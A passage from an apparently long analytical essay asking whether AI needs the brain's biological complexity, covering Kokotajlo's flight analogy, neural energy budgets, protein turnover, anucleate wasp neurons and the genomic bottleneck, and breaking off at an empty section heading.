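These limits are a reason to expect the brain to differ somewhat from the best design in another material, but we can't tell from them how big the difference is or which of the brain's features it affects.

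### A simple network ten times the size

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), makes a more direct argument about what we can infer from a complex brain. He was responding to people who pointed to the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency as reasons to think that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, was a long way off. He asks them to suppose that it needs only a simple artificial network ten times the size of his brain, trained for ten times as long. In that case, he says, his brain would look just as it does now. He gives five reasons:

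- Evolved things tend to be complex and hard to understand even where a simple design would work. Before the Wright brothers, people watched buzzards glide for miles without flapping and had no idea how they did it, and there is still no complete theory of flapping flight.
- A brain ten times bigger would use ten times the energy, make its owner less mobile and be much harder to get through the birth canal. It is better for an animal to have clever modules and instincts that achieve the same abilities in a smaller brain.
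- An animal can't easily have ten times the experience to learn from, because a longer childhood means more chances to be eaten or have an accident. Behaviour that is already built in saves learning time.
- Evolution tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so the search for clever improvements to the brain costs almost nothing extra.
- A highly capable brain with no instincts would be no use to its genes if it didn't care about survival and reproduction. Kokotajlo suggests that perhaps most of the brain's complexity is there to give animals the right goals, and adds nothing to their abilities.

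He concludes that listing things the brain has and AI lacks is almost no evidence that AI is far off, because we would find such things whether or not it was. Someone who points to a particular feature has to show both that AI needs it and that engineers won't work it out soon after they have networks that are large enough and trained enough. He thinks a good argument of this kind might exist for data efficiency (how much a system learns from a given amount of experience), though he wasn't yet convinced by the one he sketched.

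How soon engineers will work out a feature of the brain matters for forecasts, but a lower bound on the complexity intelligence needs depends only on whether that feature is necessary. The five reasons vary in how much they help settle that. Birth canals and dangerous childhoods are real constraints that computers don't share. The idea that most of the brain's complexity serves its goals is a guess, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. Goals may also be hard to separate from abilities, since an agent that doesn't know what matters will have trouble deciding what to think about.

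### The precedent of flight

Kokotajlo's example is the invention of the aeroplane. He imagines someone in the late 1800s saying that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so people will be able to build flying machines once engines match bird muscle in power for their weight. A sceptic replies that birds flap, that nobody knows how they soar or keep their balance, that the airflow between their feathers may be important, and that they took countless generations to evolve. Each objection has a close equivalent in arguments about brains and AI.

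The optimist would have been right. Kokotajlo guessed that the ratio of engine power to weight was the key variable before he had seen any figures, and then found that the ratio for the Wright brothers' Flyer was close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected data on engines from the period. Their ratios improved steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the point where they matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo had heard that the Wrights succeeded because they studied birds and tested their designs in wind tunnels. He now thinks this explains who invented the aeroplane, but that engines determined the decade in which it was invented.

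More power also makes the design problem easier. An engine with a hundred times the power for its weight could have lifted a crude craft that needed none of the Wrights' insights. Kokotajlo expects size and training time to help AI in the same way, by making it easier to find a design that works. He doesn't claim that enlarging a failed design will make it work.

Kokotajlo notes that Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines, and that most of the steam engine figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, so those ratios should be somewhat higher. The value for bird muscle comes from a single species, though he doubts that others differ much. He calls the precedent weak evidence and would like someone to check other cases where people tried to build something that already existed in nature.

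A single invention also can't show that engines were the bottleneck, because knowledge of aerodynamics was improving in the same decades. Other examples might support a different conclusion. The Sun shows that fusion can release energy, and physicists have long known that the key variables are temperature, density and confinement time, but no fusion power station supplies electricity yet. Flight may be unusually easy to copy, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas only one lineage has developed language and science.

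Aeroplanes show that flying doesn't require feathers, but they don't match birds in every way. They carry more and fly faster than any bird, yet they use far more energy and can't land on a branch. An AI that matched people at every cognitive task would be more like a machine that could do everything a bird does in the air, and we can learn less from the history of the aeroplane about how complex such a machine would have to be.

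### What a complex brain is evidence for

Kokotajlo's main argument doesn't depend on aeroplanes, and a short calculation makes it precise. Let *N* be the hypothesis that intelligence needs the brain's complexity, and *U* the hypothesis that it doesn't. Bayes' rule tells us how far to change our minds when we learn that the human brain is complex:

P(*N* | complex brain) = P(*N*) × P(complex brain | *N*) / P(complex brain)

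If *N* is true, an intelligent animal must have a complex brain, so P(complex brain | *N*) is 1. If *U* is true, the five reasons suggest that evolution would probably have produced a complex brain anyway. Suppose the probability of that is 0.95. Someone who starts out thinking that *N* and *U* are equally likely should then move to

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.513

or about 51 percent. Someone who starts at 90 percent moves to about 90.5, and someone at 10 percent to about 10.5. The brain's complexity should therefore hardly change anyone's mind.

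It still moves them slightly towards *N*. Kokotajlo's argument removes a piece of evidence that complexity is necessary, but it provides no evidence that it is unnecessary. Anyone who believes *N* for another reason, such as Chirimuuta's argument about efficient signalling, can keep believing it.

The figure of 0.95 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If evolution tended to strip out complexity that thinking didn't need, the probability might be 0.5, and the person who started at 50 percent should move to 67 percent. If it were 0.1, they should move to 91 percent. More specific evidence can shift the estimate more than the bare fact that brains are complex. For example, if model neurons without a certain molecular mechanism consistently failed at a task that real neurons could do, that would be much less likely under *U* than under *N*.

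### Simpler designs may need more computing

A machine's designers can leave out whatever the brain has only for upkeep and growth, which reduces what the machine needs. But the constraints on living tissue also made brains compact, which increases what a machine needs to match them.

Three of Kokotajlo's five reasons treat complexity as a way to save other resources. Clever modules save tissue and energy, instincts save learning time, and evolution's long search found both. On this account, the complexity is useful, and a designer who leaves it out has to compensate with size or training. Kokotajlo's example allows for this with a network ten times as large, trained for ten times as long. That would take about a hundred times the training compute, assuming compute per step grows in proportion to the network's size.

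Limited energy is the clearest example of a biological constraint on the brain. Sandberg estimates that a brain has only enough energy for about 1 percent of its neurons to fire at once, so it probably represents things with small groups of active cells. A computer with cheap electricity can keep more of its units active. But if engineers don't discover how the brain does so much with so few spikes, their machines may need far more activity to do the same work.

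We can use Kurzweil's estimates to see how these effects could combine. He thinks about 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to do what the brain does, compared with 10^19 to simulate its dendrites and synapses in detail. If networks of simple units needed ten times his lower figure to make up for the detail they lack, the total would be 10^17, still a hundred times less than the detailed simulation. If they needed ten thousand times as much, the total would be 10^20, and the simple design would take more computing than the detailed one.

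A simple design that needed more computing than the brain wouldn't show that intelligence requires at least as much computing as the brain uses, since another design might need less. But it would mean that people could be right that complexity is unnecessary and still be wrong to expect intelligent machines to need little computing. The argument from evolution predicts that a simple design would save computing in some ways and need more in others, so researchers have to measure the net effect.

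### Complexity with no benefit

Some of the brain's complexity may have no benefit, although both sides have so far assumed that it helps with either thinking or staying alive. In 1999 the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus described a way organisms could become more complex without benefiting. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) explains the theory and lists many features of cells that may have arisen this way.

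Suppose protein A does a job by itself, and protein B happens to stick to A and hold it in shape. Then a mutation makes A unstable. Natural selection would remove this mutation if B were absent, but B keeps A working, so the mutation does no harm and can spread through the population by chance. From then on, A works only when B is present. The cell now needs two proteins for a job that one used to do, and it does the job no better than before.

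In this account, the solution exists before the problem, whereas evolutionary explanations usually start with a problem and have a complex solution evolve afterwards. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (Catherall-Ostler and Dixit, 2025) describes the process as a ratchet because it is more likely to repeat than to reverse. One likely reason is that many different mutations can make A more dependent on B, while few will restore exactly what A has lost.

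*Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022) describes how RNA molecules with no function can become necessary. Where selection is weak, these molecules can persist long enough for some to happen to acquire an activity that overlaps with that of a working part. The working part can then deteriorate until the cell needs both. Michael Gray and colleagues argued in 2010 that many of the cell's molecular machines have more components than their basic jobs seem to require, and proposed this ratchet-like process as a possible cause. In *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity* (2007), Michael Lynch had warned biologists against assuming that selection explains complexity. He put more weight on mutation and chance, which have more influence when a species' population is small, as those of large animals tend to be.

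Biologists do not know how much complexity arose this way. Stoltzfus (2012), in *Constructive neutral evolution*, presents the theory as a possibility that matters whether or not the process is common. Other biologists think complexity increases mostly because selection favours specialised parts that divide the work. *Mapping life’s disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026) reports no consensus between the two accounts.

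A further objection comes from Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011), who note in *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* that complexity is a disadvantage in a standard mathematical model of adaptation, devised by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, and is therefore unlikely to emerge. Complexity in that model means the number of traits that selection acts on, which is not the same as the number of parts in a cell. But the objection still applies to brains, because brain tissue uses so much energy. One more protein uses so little of a neuron's energy that selection might never act on it, whereas a billion useless neurons would be a serious burden. So the theory may explain some of the detail inside neurons, but it is a poor explanation of the brain's size. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit argue that the ratchet also affects the behaviour of whole animals, which would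 extend it beyond molecules.

If the ratchet did shape neurons, it complicates the common practice of removing a part to find out what it does. Someone who removed B would see the cell stop working and correctly conclude that the cell needs B. But a machine could use the equivalent of the original A, which never needed B.

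## What brain tissue spends on staying alive

Kurzweil thinks upkeep accounts for most of a neuron's complexity. Energy use is the aspect of upkeep that biologists have measured best. Their estimates of upkeep's share of the brain's energy range from about a fifth to a half, partly because they disagree about which uses of energy count as upkeep.

### The energy budget

Cells power most of their work with ATP, a molecule that brain cells make mainly from glucose and oxygen. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated how much ATP each step of signalling uses in rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. When a neuron signals, sodium ions flow in, and pumps in its membrane use one ATP molecule for every three ions they push back out. We can therefore calculate how much ATP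 spikes use from the number of ions that enter during a spike and how often neurons fire. The same method works for synapses and for the slow leak of ions into a resting cell.

Attwell and Laughlin predicted that 47 percent of signalling energy goes to spikes, 34 percent to the receiving side of synapses and 13 percent to the resting potential, the voltage a neuron maintains when it isn't firing. Recycling glutamate, the main chemical messenger, takes another 3 percent.

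The figure for spikes was too high. Attwell and Laughlin had multiplied the theoretical minimum of sodium that a spike needs by four, a factor taken from the giant axon of the squid. In that axon, sodium flows in while potassium is already flowing out, which wastes much of the current. Later recordings showed that neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only 24 percent more sodium than the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) redid the calculation in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* and got 21 percent for spikes, 50 percent for the receiving side of synapses and 20 percent for resting potentials. These estimates may change again, since *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that earlier work underestimated the energy used to recycle vesicles, the tiny sacs that hold chemical messengers.

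All these percentages are shares of signalling energy. A full budget also has to include upkeep, which physiologists call housekeeping: replacing proteins and fats, moving materials along axons and so on. Howarth and colleagues give full budgets for two parts of the rat brain:

| Share of total energy | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellum |
|---|---|---|
| Resting potentials | 15% | 34% |
| Spikes | 16% | 10% |
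| Synapses | 44% | 18% |
| Housekeeping | 25% | 38% |

The two parts differ mainly because the cerebellum has so many granule cells. These are very small neurons that receive few signals, but each has to maintain a voltage along an axon about 4.5 millimetres long.

Both housekeeping figures are indirect estimates. For the cortex, Howarth and colleagues assumed a quarter. For the cerebellum, they took the energy that conscious rats use there, subtracted the energy they predicted for signalling and assigned the rest to housekeeping. The same method gives a higher share for the cortex. They predict that signalling there uses about 20 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, while measured totals for rat grey matter range from 33 to 50. If housekeeping accounted for the whole difference, its share would be between 38 and 59 percent.

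In Peter Lennie's 2003 energy budget for the human cortex, resting cells account for more of the total. According to Sandberg's summary, neurons' resting potentials use 28 percent of the energy, glia's resting potentials use 10 percent, spikes use 13 percent, and releasing and recycling chemical messengers uses about 1 percent. The result depends heavily on how often neurons fire. Sandberg notes that an average above 3.1 spikes per second would use more energy than the human brain has, yet Howarth and colleagues assume 4 per second for rats.

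### Where upkeep ends and signalling begins

Researchers can also measure upkeep more directly by blocking the sodium pumps, which stops signalling, and seeing how much energy the brain still uses. Experiments of this kind put upkeep at around 45 percent of the resting brain's energy, according to Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*. Engl and Attwell (2015) likewise put it at just under half in *Non-signalling energy use in the brain*.

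Other estimates are lower. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* cites work by Hyder and colleagues that puts the non-signalling share at about a fifth of the total. Wei Chen told Scientific American that he suspected it was about a third in a fully awake brain. Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different tissues. *Tackling Dysfunction of Mitochondrial Bioenergetics in the Brain* puts the share at 30 percent in grey matter but 80 percent in white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance axons, so a figure for the whole brain should be higher than one for grey matter alone.

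The resting potential raises a different kind of disagreement, over whether to count the energy it uses as upkeep or signalling. Ions constantly leak through a neuron's membrane, and pumps have to keep pushing them back. This work could count as upkeep because it continues even if the cell never fires, or as signalling because spikes depend on the voltage it maintains. In experiments that block the pumps, all the energy used for the resting potential is counted as signalling, because the same pumps support both. Counting it as upkeep instead would raise upkeep's share of Howarth's budgets from 25 to 40 percent in the cortex and from 38 to 72 percent in the cerebellum. More precise measurements wouldn't settle this, because people could agree on every number and still classify the resting potential differently.

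Synapses also use energy when a neuron is silent, because their vesicles leak and the cell has to make up for it. The neuroscientist Timothy Ryan suggests in Live Science's *We finally know why the brain uses so much energy* that this leak may be a tradeoff for refilling vesicles quickly.

A machine also has to keep its parts ready to work. The most common kind of computer memory, for example, stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite it many times a second. Machines may therefore need to use energy to stay ready, as brains do, but they don't have to use it to pump sodium.

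### What the housekeeping consists of

Engl and colleagues studied which upkeep processes use the most energy in thin slices of brain from ten-day-old rats. They blocked one process at a time with drugs and measured how much the tissue's oxygen use fell. Much of the energy went to rebuilding the cytoskeleton, the internal scaffolding that gives a cell its shape. It consists partly of filaments of a protein called actin, which continually gain material at one end and lose it at the other, and partly of larger tubes that also grow and shrink. Rebuilding the actin took 25 percent of the slice's energy and rebuilding the tubes took 22 percent. Making fats and proteins together took 18 percent, probably nearly all of it for fats, because blocking protein production alone had no detectable effect.

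These shares are probably too high for a living adult brain. The slices had almost no electrical activity, so upkeep made up more of the total, and the neurons of such young rats are still growing. The slices used 0.47 units of oxygen per minute, compared with roughly 1.8 in the brains of anaesthetised rats. If the processes used the same amount of oxygen per minute in both, they would take about 17 percent of the living brain's energy instead of 65, and much of the 45 percent found by blocking the pumps would remain unexplained. Engl and Attwell report earlier estimates for actin that are even further apart, from under 1 percent of the brain's energy to half of the energy that neurons use.

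Two of the results bear directly on Kurzweil's claim. First, neither of the drugs that stopped the cytoskeleton from rebuilding itself changed how often neurons received excitatory signals, so signalling continued for at least several minutes without the two kinds of upkeep that use the most energy. Second, making proteins uses very little energy, although it is one of the most intricate things a cell does. A process's energy use is therefore a poor guide to its complexity, and we couldn't use even an exact energy budget to work out what fraction of a neuron's detail is there to keep it alive.

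Actin is also hard to classify as pure upkeep. It helps shape synapses and affects how they work, and signalling changes how fast actin turns over. Engl and colleagues describe housekeeping as the scaffold on which signalling, learning and memory depend.

### Why concentrating costs so little

In *The metabolic costs of cognition* (2025), Jamadar, Behler and colleagues reviewed studies that tracked the brain's glucose consumption and blood flow. They concluded that the brain uses only about 5 percent more energy during demanding tasks than at rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). Marcus Raichle writes in *The restless brain* that researchers first noticed more than 50 years ago how little a task adds to the brain's energy use.

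A resting brain is still processing information, so it doesn't follow that 95 percent of the brain's energy goes on upkeep. People lying in a scanner with nothing to do recall the past and plan dinner, while their brains keep regulating heart rate, breathing, temperature and blood sugar. The neuroscientist Jordan Theriault speculates that most of the energy the brain uses at rest goes on predicting what the body will need next. Raichle reports estimates that 60 to 80 percent of the brain's energy goes on signalling, though he treats them with caution.

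The brain regulates the body by signalling, so these budgets don't count that work as upkeep, even though it keeps the animal alive. A computer has no blood sugar to control, so if Theriault is right, much of the brain's signalling might be unnecessary for a machine that only had to reason or talk. Researchers don't know how much of the base load goes to regulating the body, and an animal may use the same predictions to run its body and to understand its surroundings.

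### Keeping a memory while replacing its parts

Upkeep also includes maintaining the strength of synapses, which depends on proteins that cells continually break down and replace. This barely shows up in energy budgets because it takes intricate machinery more than energy. In *Local and global influences on protein turnover in neurons and glia* (2018), Dörrbaum and colleagues fed cultured rat brain cells amino acids containing heavier atoms than usual, to tell new proteins from old ones. They measured half-lives for more than 5,100 proteins, ranging from less than a day to more than 20 days. In the same year, Fornasiero and colleagues found that some proteins in the living mouse brain last far longer.

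Suppose a synapse's proteins have a half-life of five days. After a year they will have gone through 73 half-lives, and the fraction of the original molecules still there will be

(1/2)^73 ≈ 10^-22

A synapse contains far fewer than 10^22 protein molecules, so in practice none of the originals would be left. Yet people remember events from decades ago. For a synapse to keep its strength, something has to pass its state from the old molecules to their replacements.

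Francis Crick suggested how this could work in *Memory and molecular turnover* (1984). In his proposal, the relevant proteins come in pairs, and a small chemical tag on both halves of a pair marks the synapse as strong. When the cell replaces one half, the new half arrives without a tag. An enzyme then tags any half whose partner already has a tag, which restores the pair. The enzyme doesn't act on pairs with no tags, so weak synapses stay weak. The synapse loses its state only if both halves of many pairs disappear before the enzyme can act.

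Tsokas and colleagues (2024) found evidence in mice of another arrangement that outlasts its parts. PKMζ, an enzyme that strengthens synapses, binds there to a protein called KIBRA. Individual PKMζ molecules don't last long, but new ones keep binding. Drugs that blocked the binding disrupted month-old memories without measurably changing ordinary transmission between neurons.

An artificial network doesn't have this problem in the same form. Its parameters are numbers, which a computer can copy exactly, and its memory chips don't replace their own material every few days. A machine still has to store what it learns, but it can use much simpler means. The machinery that carries a synapse's state from one set of molecules to the next is therefore one of the best candidates for complexity that a machine could do without. In an animal, that machinery is still tied to thinking, because blocking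 it can erase what the animal has learned. Cells also need to make new proteins to form lasting memories.

### Many settings that work

Neurons also have to replace their ion channels. A typical neuron has many types of channel, and the balance between them determines whether it fires steadily, in bursts or not at all. Eve Marder and her colleagues have studied how neurons maintain that balance, mostly in a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters.

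In 2014, O'Leary, Williams, Marder and colleagues proposed a simple mechanism by which neurons could regulate their ion channels. Calcium enters a neuron when the neuron is active, so the average calcium level inside the cell indicates how active it has been. In their model, the cell makes more or fewer channels depending on how far calcium is from a target level. Each type of channel responds at its own rate, and these rates set the proportions of the types. The cell therefore doesn't need a separate record of how many of each channel it should have. When the researchers removed one type of channel from the model, the others sometimes compensated completely, but in other cases the regulation itself made the neuron malfunction.

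This kind of regulation works only if more than one combination of channels is good enough. Prinz, Bucher and Marder tested that in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). They used three model cells to simulate the part of the stomach circuit that produces a repeating three-part rhythm. They ran more than 20 million versions, varying the synaptic strengths and the electrical properties of each cell, and compared the results with recordings from lobsters. About 2 percent of the versions matched the real rhythm, and some of these produced nearly identical activity with very different settings.

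The same identifiable neuron also varies among real animals. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) found that its potassium currents could differ two- to fourfold in size from one crab to another.

These results suggest that much of what a biologist could measure in one neuron is specific to that animal, and that the circuit would work with other values. A machine would need only one working combination, not the mechanisms that keep finding new ones as channels wear out. But the values can't be arbitrary, because about 98 percent of the versions that Prinz and colleagues tried did not match. The values have to suit each other, and an average of several working combinations may not work. The circuit also only had to produce a rhythm, so the experiment doesn't show how much the values could vary in a circuit that has to store memories or recognise objects.

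### A wasp whose neurons lose their nuclei

*Megaphragma* wasps provide a natural test of how much upkeep a working brain needs from moment to moment. They are about a fifth of a millimetre long and lay their eggs inside the eggs of other insects. In *The smallest insects evolve anucleate neurons* (2012), Alexey Polilov reported that the wasp's central nervous system has about 7,400 nuclei while it is a pupa. Shortly before the adult emerges, the cell bodies of most neurons break down, and only 339 to 372 nuclei remain. The adult can still fly and search for hosts.

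The nucleus contains a cell's genes, and without one a neuron can't make the RNA copies it needs to keep producing proteins. About 95 percent of the wasp's neurons therefore work without the equipment most cells use to renew themselves. Polilov and colleagues reported in 2023 that tiny wasps have lost these nuclei independently in at least two lineages. In the same year, Chua and colleagues reconstructed the early visual system of *Megaphragma viggianii* from electron microscope images. Each eye has only 29 facets, and the first stage of visual processing behind it uses six types of neuron.

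This is good evidence that a neuron can process signals without reading its genes at the same time. *Megaphragma* needs its genes to build its brain, but mostly not to run it. Human red blood cells also lose their nuclei as they mature, and they go on carrying oxygen for about four months.

The adult wasp lives for only about five days, though, which is within the range of protein half-lives that Dörrbaum and colleagues measured in rat cells. If the wasp's proteins last about as long, many of those present at the start of adulthood will still be working when it dies, and it never has to preserve a memory while its proteins are repeatedly replaced. Its neurons still need energy, working pumps and the proteins they made earlier. We also don't know what the few hundred remaining nuclei contribute. The wasp doesn't show that a brain could go without renewal for decades, but a machine made of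 more durable parts would need less renewal.

### When food is scarce

Chirimuuta argues that upkeep and signalling generally aren't separate, though the wasp suggests they can be. She agrees with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that the line between the brain's metabolism and its information processing is "porous". Computer designers make an effort to separate the two, for example by adding fans so that heat doesn't disturb the circuits, but she thinks evolution had no reason to. She cites Rosa Cao's work on how closely the chains of reactions that carry signals in the brain resemble ordinary metabolic ones.

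The need to save energy has affected how neurons signal. Quanta Magazine describes a 2023 review by the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey, who points out that neurons would transmit the most information by firing about 250 times a second, but they average about 4. When a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse releases its chemical messenger only about 20 percent of the time. Both figures make more sense if evolution favoured transmitting the most information per ATP molecule, which would put the best firing rate below 10 per second.

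Padamsey and colleagues tested the connection directly in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2022). They restricted the food of one group of mice and recorded from neurons in the visual cortex. The currents through the neurons' synaptic receptors were weaker than in well-fed mice, which reduced the energy used at synapses by 29 percent. The neurons still fired at normal rates because their resting voltage was closer to the spike threshold and their membranes were more sensitive to small currents.

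Saving energy made the mice's vision less precise. A neuron in the visual cortex typically responds best to edges at a particular angle, and in the hungry mice these neurons responded to a 32 percent broader range of angles. The mice were also worse at telling similar angles apart. They had less leptin, a hormone whose level reflects how much fat an animal has stored, and giving them leptin restored the precision.

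In these mice, leptin, a hormone that tracks body fat, changed how accurately the brain represented the world, partly by changing the resting potential. A model of the cell that held the resting potential constant, as if it only kept the cell alive, would therefore miss part of this effect. But the experiment doesn't show that precise vision requires leptin or fat reserves. A machine on mains electricity could stay at the well-fed setting, though it would still have to use energy or some other resource to be precise. Mice have the hormone because they sometimes go hungry, but any system that has to tell similar angles apart needs signals clear enough to distinguish them.

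## What growth, birth and body size impose on brains

Unlike a computer, which a factory assembles from finished parts following a complete plan, a brain has to grow from a single fertilised egg, using energy that at first comes from the mother, and then run a body. These requirements explain some features of brains that a machine's designer could leave out.

### A genome too small to list the wiring

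The human genome is a sequence of about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, so it carries at most 2 bits of information, and the whole genome can hold at most

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.2 × 10^9 bits

or about 0.8 gigabytes. A list of the brain's wiring would need far more space. To record where a synapse leads, the list has to pick out one of 86 billion neurons, which takes log2(8.6 × 10^10), or about 36 bits. For 10^14 synapses that comes to

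10^14 × 36 = 3.6 × 10^15 bits

which is about 580,000 times what the genome can hold. (Nowinski's figure of 6 petabytes is larger mainly because he assumed nearly nine times as many synapses.) Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, did almost the same calculation and put the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, though his own numbers give a factor of about 600,000.

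Even if each neuron connected only to neurons among its nearest 100,000, so that 17 bits were enough for each synapse, the list of connections would still be more than 250,000 times too long to fit in the genome. Very small animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has a genome of about 2 × 10^8 bits, while a full table of the connections among its 302 neurons takes only about 9 × 10^4 bits, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024).

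A mammal's genome therefore has to encode rules for growing the wiring. Zador's simplest example is "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which produces a grid of any size. Real rules are more elaborate, and many depend on molecules that growing axons recognise on the surfaces of other cells. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that some of the guidance comes from cell division itself. Related cells have similar patterns of gene activity and tend to lie near each other, so cell division leaves gradients of gene activity that axons can follow across the tissue.

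*Lost in translation* concludes from the size of the genome that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person. This conclusion follows only for wiring that short rules can't produce, because a short rule can generate the same elaborate pattern in everyone.

An animal can't pass its synapses on to its offspring, which have to grow and learn their own. Their brains therefore need molecules that guide axons to their targets. A computer doesn't need them, because engineers can copy the wiring and all the parameters of a trained network to it as a file.

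### Kurzweil, Myers and what a small genome limits

Kurzweil argued from the small size of the genome well before he answered Allen and Greaves in *Kurzweil responds* (October 2011). In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) estimated that describing the state of an adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, about a billion times more than describing its design. He compared the brain to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate image generated by a six-character formula.

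Kurzweil also argued about it with the biologist P. Z. Myers. According to reports in August 2010, Kurzweil said in another talk that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain, because the brain's share of the genome is roughly that size. Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the brain's design isn't in the genome at all. In his view, the genome is only the data, and the program is the organism's development, in which billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he says would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. Biologists couldn't work out what RHEB does from its sequence, and needed experiments to find that it affects cell growth by interacting with several other proteins.

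Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to reconstruct a brain from the genome, and had claimed only that the genome limits how much information a brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, objected that the amount of information at the start of a process doesn't limit the complexity of the process if later steps keep adding more. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip, for example, wouldn't show that Microsoft Word is simple. The neurologist Steven Novella sided mostly with Myers in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, pointing out that a brain interacts with its environment from the start. The visual cortex organises itself properly only if it receives visual input.

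Some neuroanatomists reason as Kurzweil does. In a note in *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* (DeFelipe, Douglas and colleagues, 2016), Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin estimate that a record of every synapse in one human brain over a lifetime would fill about 10^22 bytes. An embryo builds the whole animal from about a gigabyte. They cite a mathematical result that no process can produce an object more complex than the program and data that went into it, and infer that the synapse record would be hugely redundant. They want researchers to look for the rules of growth instead.

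The result they cite also bears out Myers's point that an adult brain can hold far more information than the genome does. A brain's "data" include whatever reaches it from outside the genome, such as the contents of the egg, a lifetime of experience and molecular accidents. But this supports the case for complexity less than it might seem to, because random differences between neurons add information without necessarily adding ability, and a machine can learn from experience too. An AI system's training code is also very short compared with the network it produces.

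Chemistry supplies much of the rest. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare several metaphors for the genome, including a recipe, which can leave out the chemistry of baking because it happens in the oven anyway. They prefer to compare the genome to the most compressed layer of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, such as pictures of horses, into short lists of numbers and can generate new images from such lists. The embryo corresponds to the decoder, the half of the network that turns the numbers back into an image, but unlike an artificial decoder, it has to build itself as it develops.

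On this picture, a small genome is compatible with a brain that is very hard to understand. Someone with the whole genome would still need to simulate the cells that read it, and would learn little about how the finished brain works. The genome does provide another existence proof about design information, since less than a gigabyte of inherited instructions, together with an egg, a mother and an upbringing, is enough to produce a person. It does not show how large or detailed a brain needs to be.

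### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and wiring the genomic bottleneck, and he thinks it may be useful. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and mice raised by a mother of the other species still dig their own species' shape. Short wiring rules have to be fairly general, so Zador expects them to carry over to new situations better than a detailed list of connections would.

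Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a small "genome" can specify a network that works without training. They used a large artificial network to do the task and a smaller one as the genome. The smaller network took binary labels for any two neurons in the larger one and output the strength of the connection between them. They trained the larger network briefly, fitted the smaller one to the resulting weights, used it to generate new weights for the larger one, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

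The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The larger network had 636,010 parameters and the smaller one 1,973, a 322-fold compression. A freshly generated network classified 94 percent of new digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98 percent for a fully trained network and 10 percent for guessing. With 1,038-fold compression, it classified 79 percent correctly. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so it depended on how the weights were arranged.

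| Task | Compression | Correct with no further training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The networks for photographs started ahead but learned no faster than networks with random starting weights. The evidence that the bottleneck extracts general rules is mixed. Networks generated for digits were slightly slower than untrained ones at learning to classify clothing. But when the researchers reused only the first two layers of the photograph network to read house numbers, the compressed version learned faster than a direct copy. In a task where a simulated cheetah had to run forward, ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as sliding on its back. Cheetahs controlled by the compressed networks ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity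 stronger.

These networks are small, and the highest compression that kept performance nearly intact was about 3,500-fold, for a network playing a video game. The human brain's gap is more than a hundred times wider, although experience fills some of it. Larger networks may be compressible further, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each neuron's label. Labels of 37 digits would be enough to tell 86 billion neurons apart, but a compact rule for wiring them may not exist.

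Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used the same idea to build memory networks out of repeated modules, adding one module for each extra digit the network had to remember. The number of trained parameters grew with every module when they trained the connections between modules directly, but stayed nearly constant when a small network generated those connections. Networks with small modules were also more robust to random changes in their connections. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), networks grown from a simulated genome were 8.4 times as likely to be competent as randomly wired ones. However, that figure is based on only 65 competent random networks, whose weights also followed a different distribution from those of the grown networks.

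So a large network can do useful work even if the description of its weights is small. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed that description, but they still had to run the full network, which took as much compute as before.

Zador argues that intelligent machines will have to resemble brains, because what people call general intelligence is a set of specifically human capacities that only a machine built on the brain's design principles could match. In 2019 he also pointed out that artificial networks were nowhere near a four-year-old's command of language. Language models have since changed that without growing from anything like a genome, so his argument is now stronger for physical skills than for verbal ones.

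### What a mother can supply

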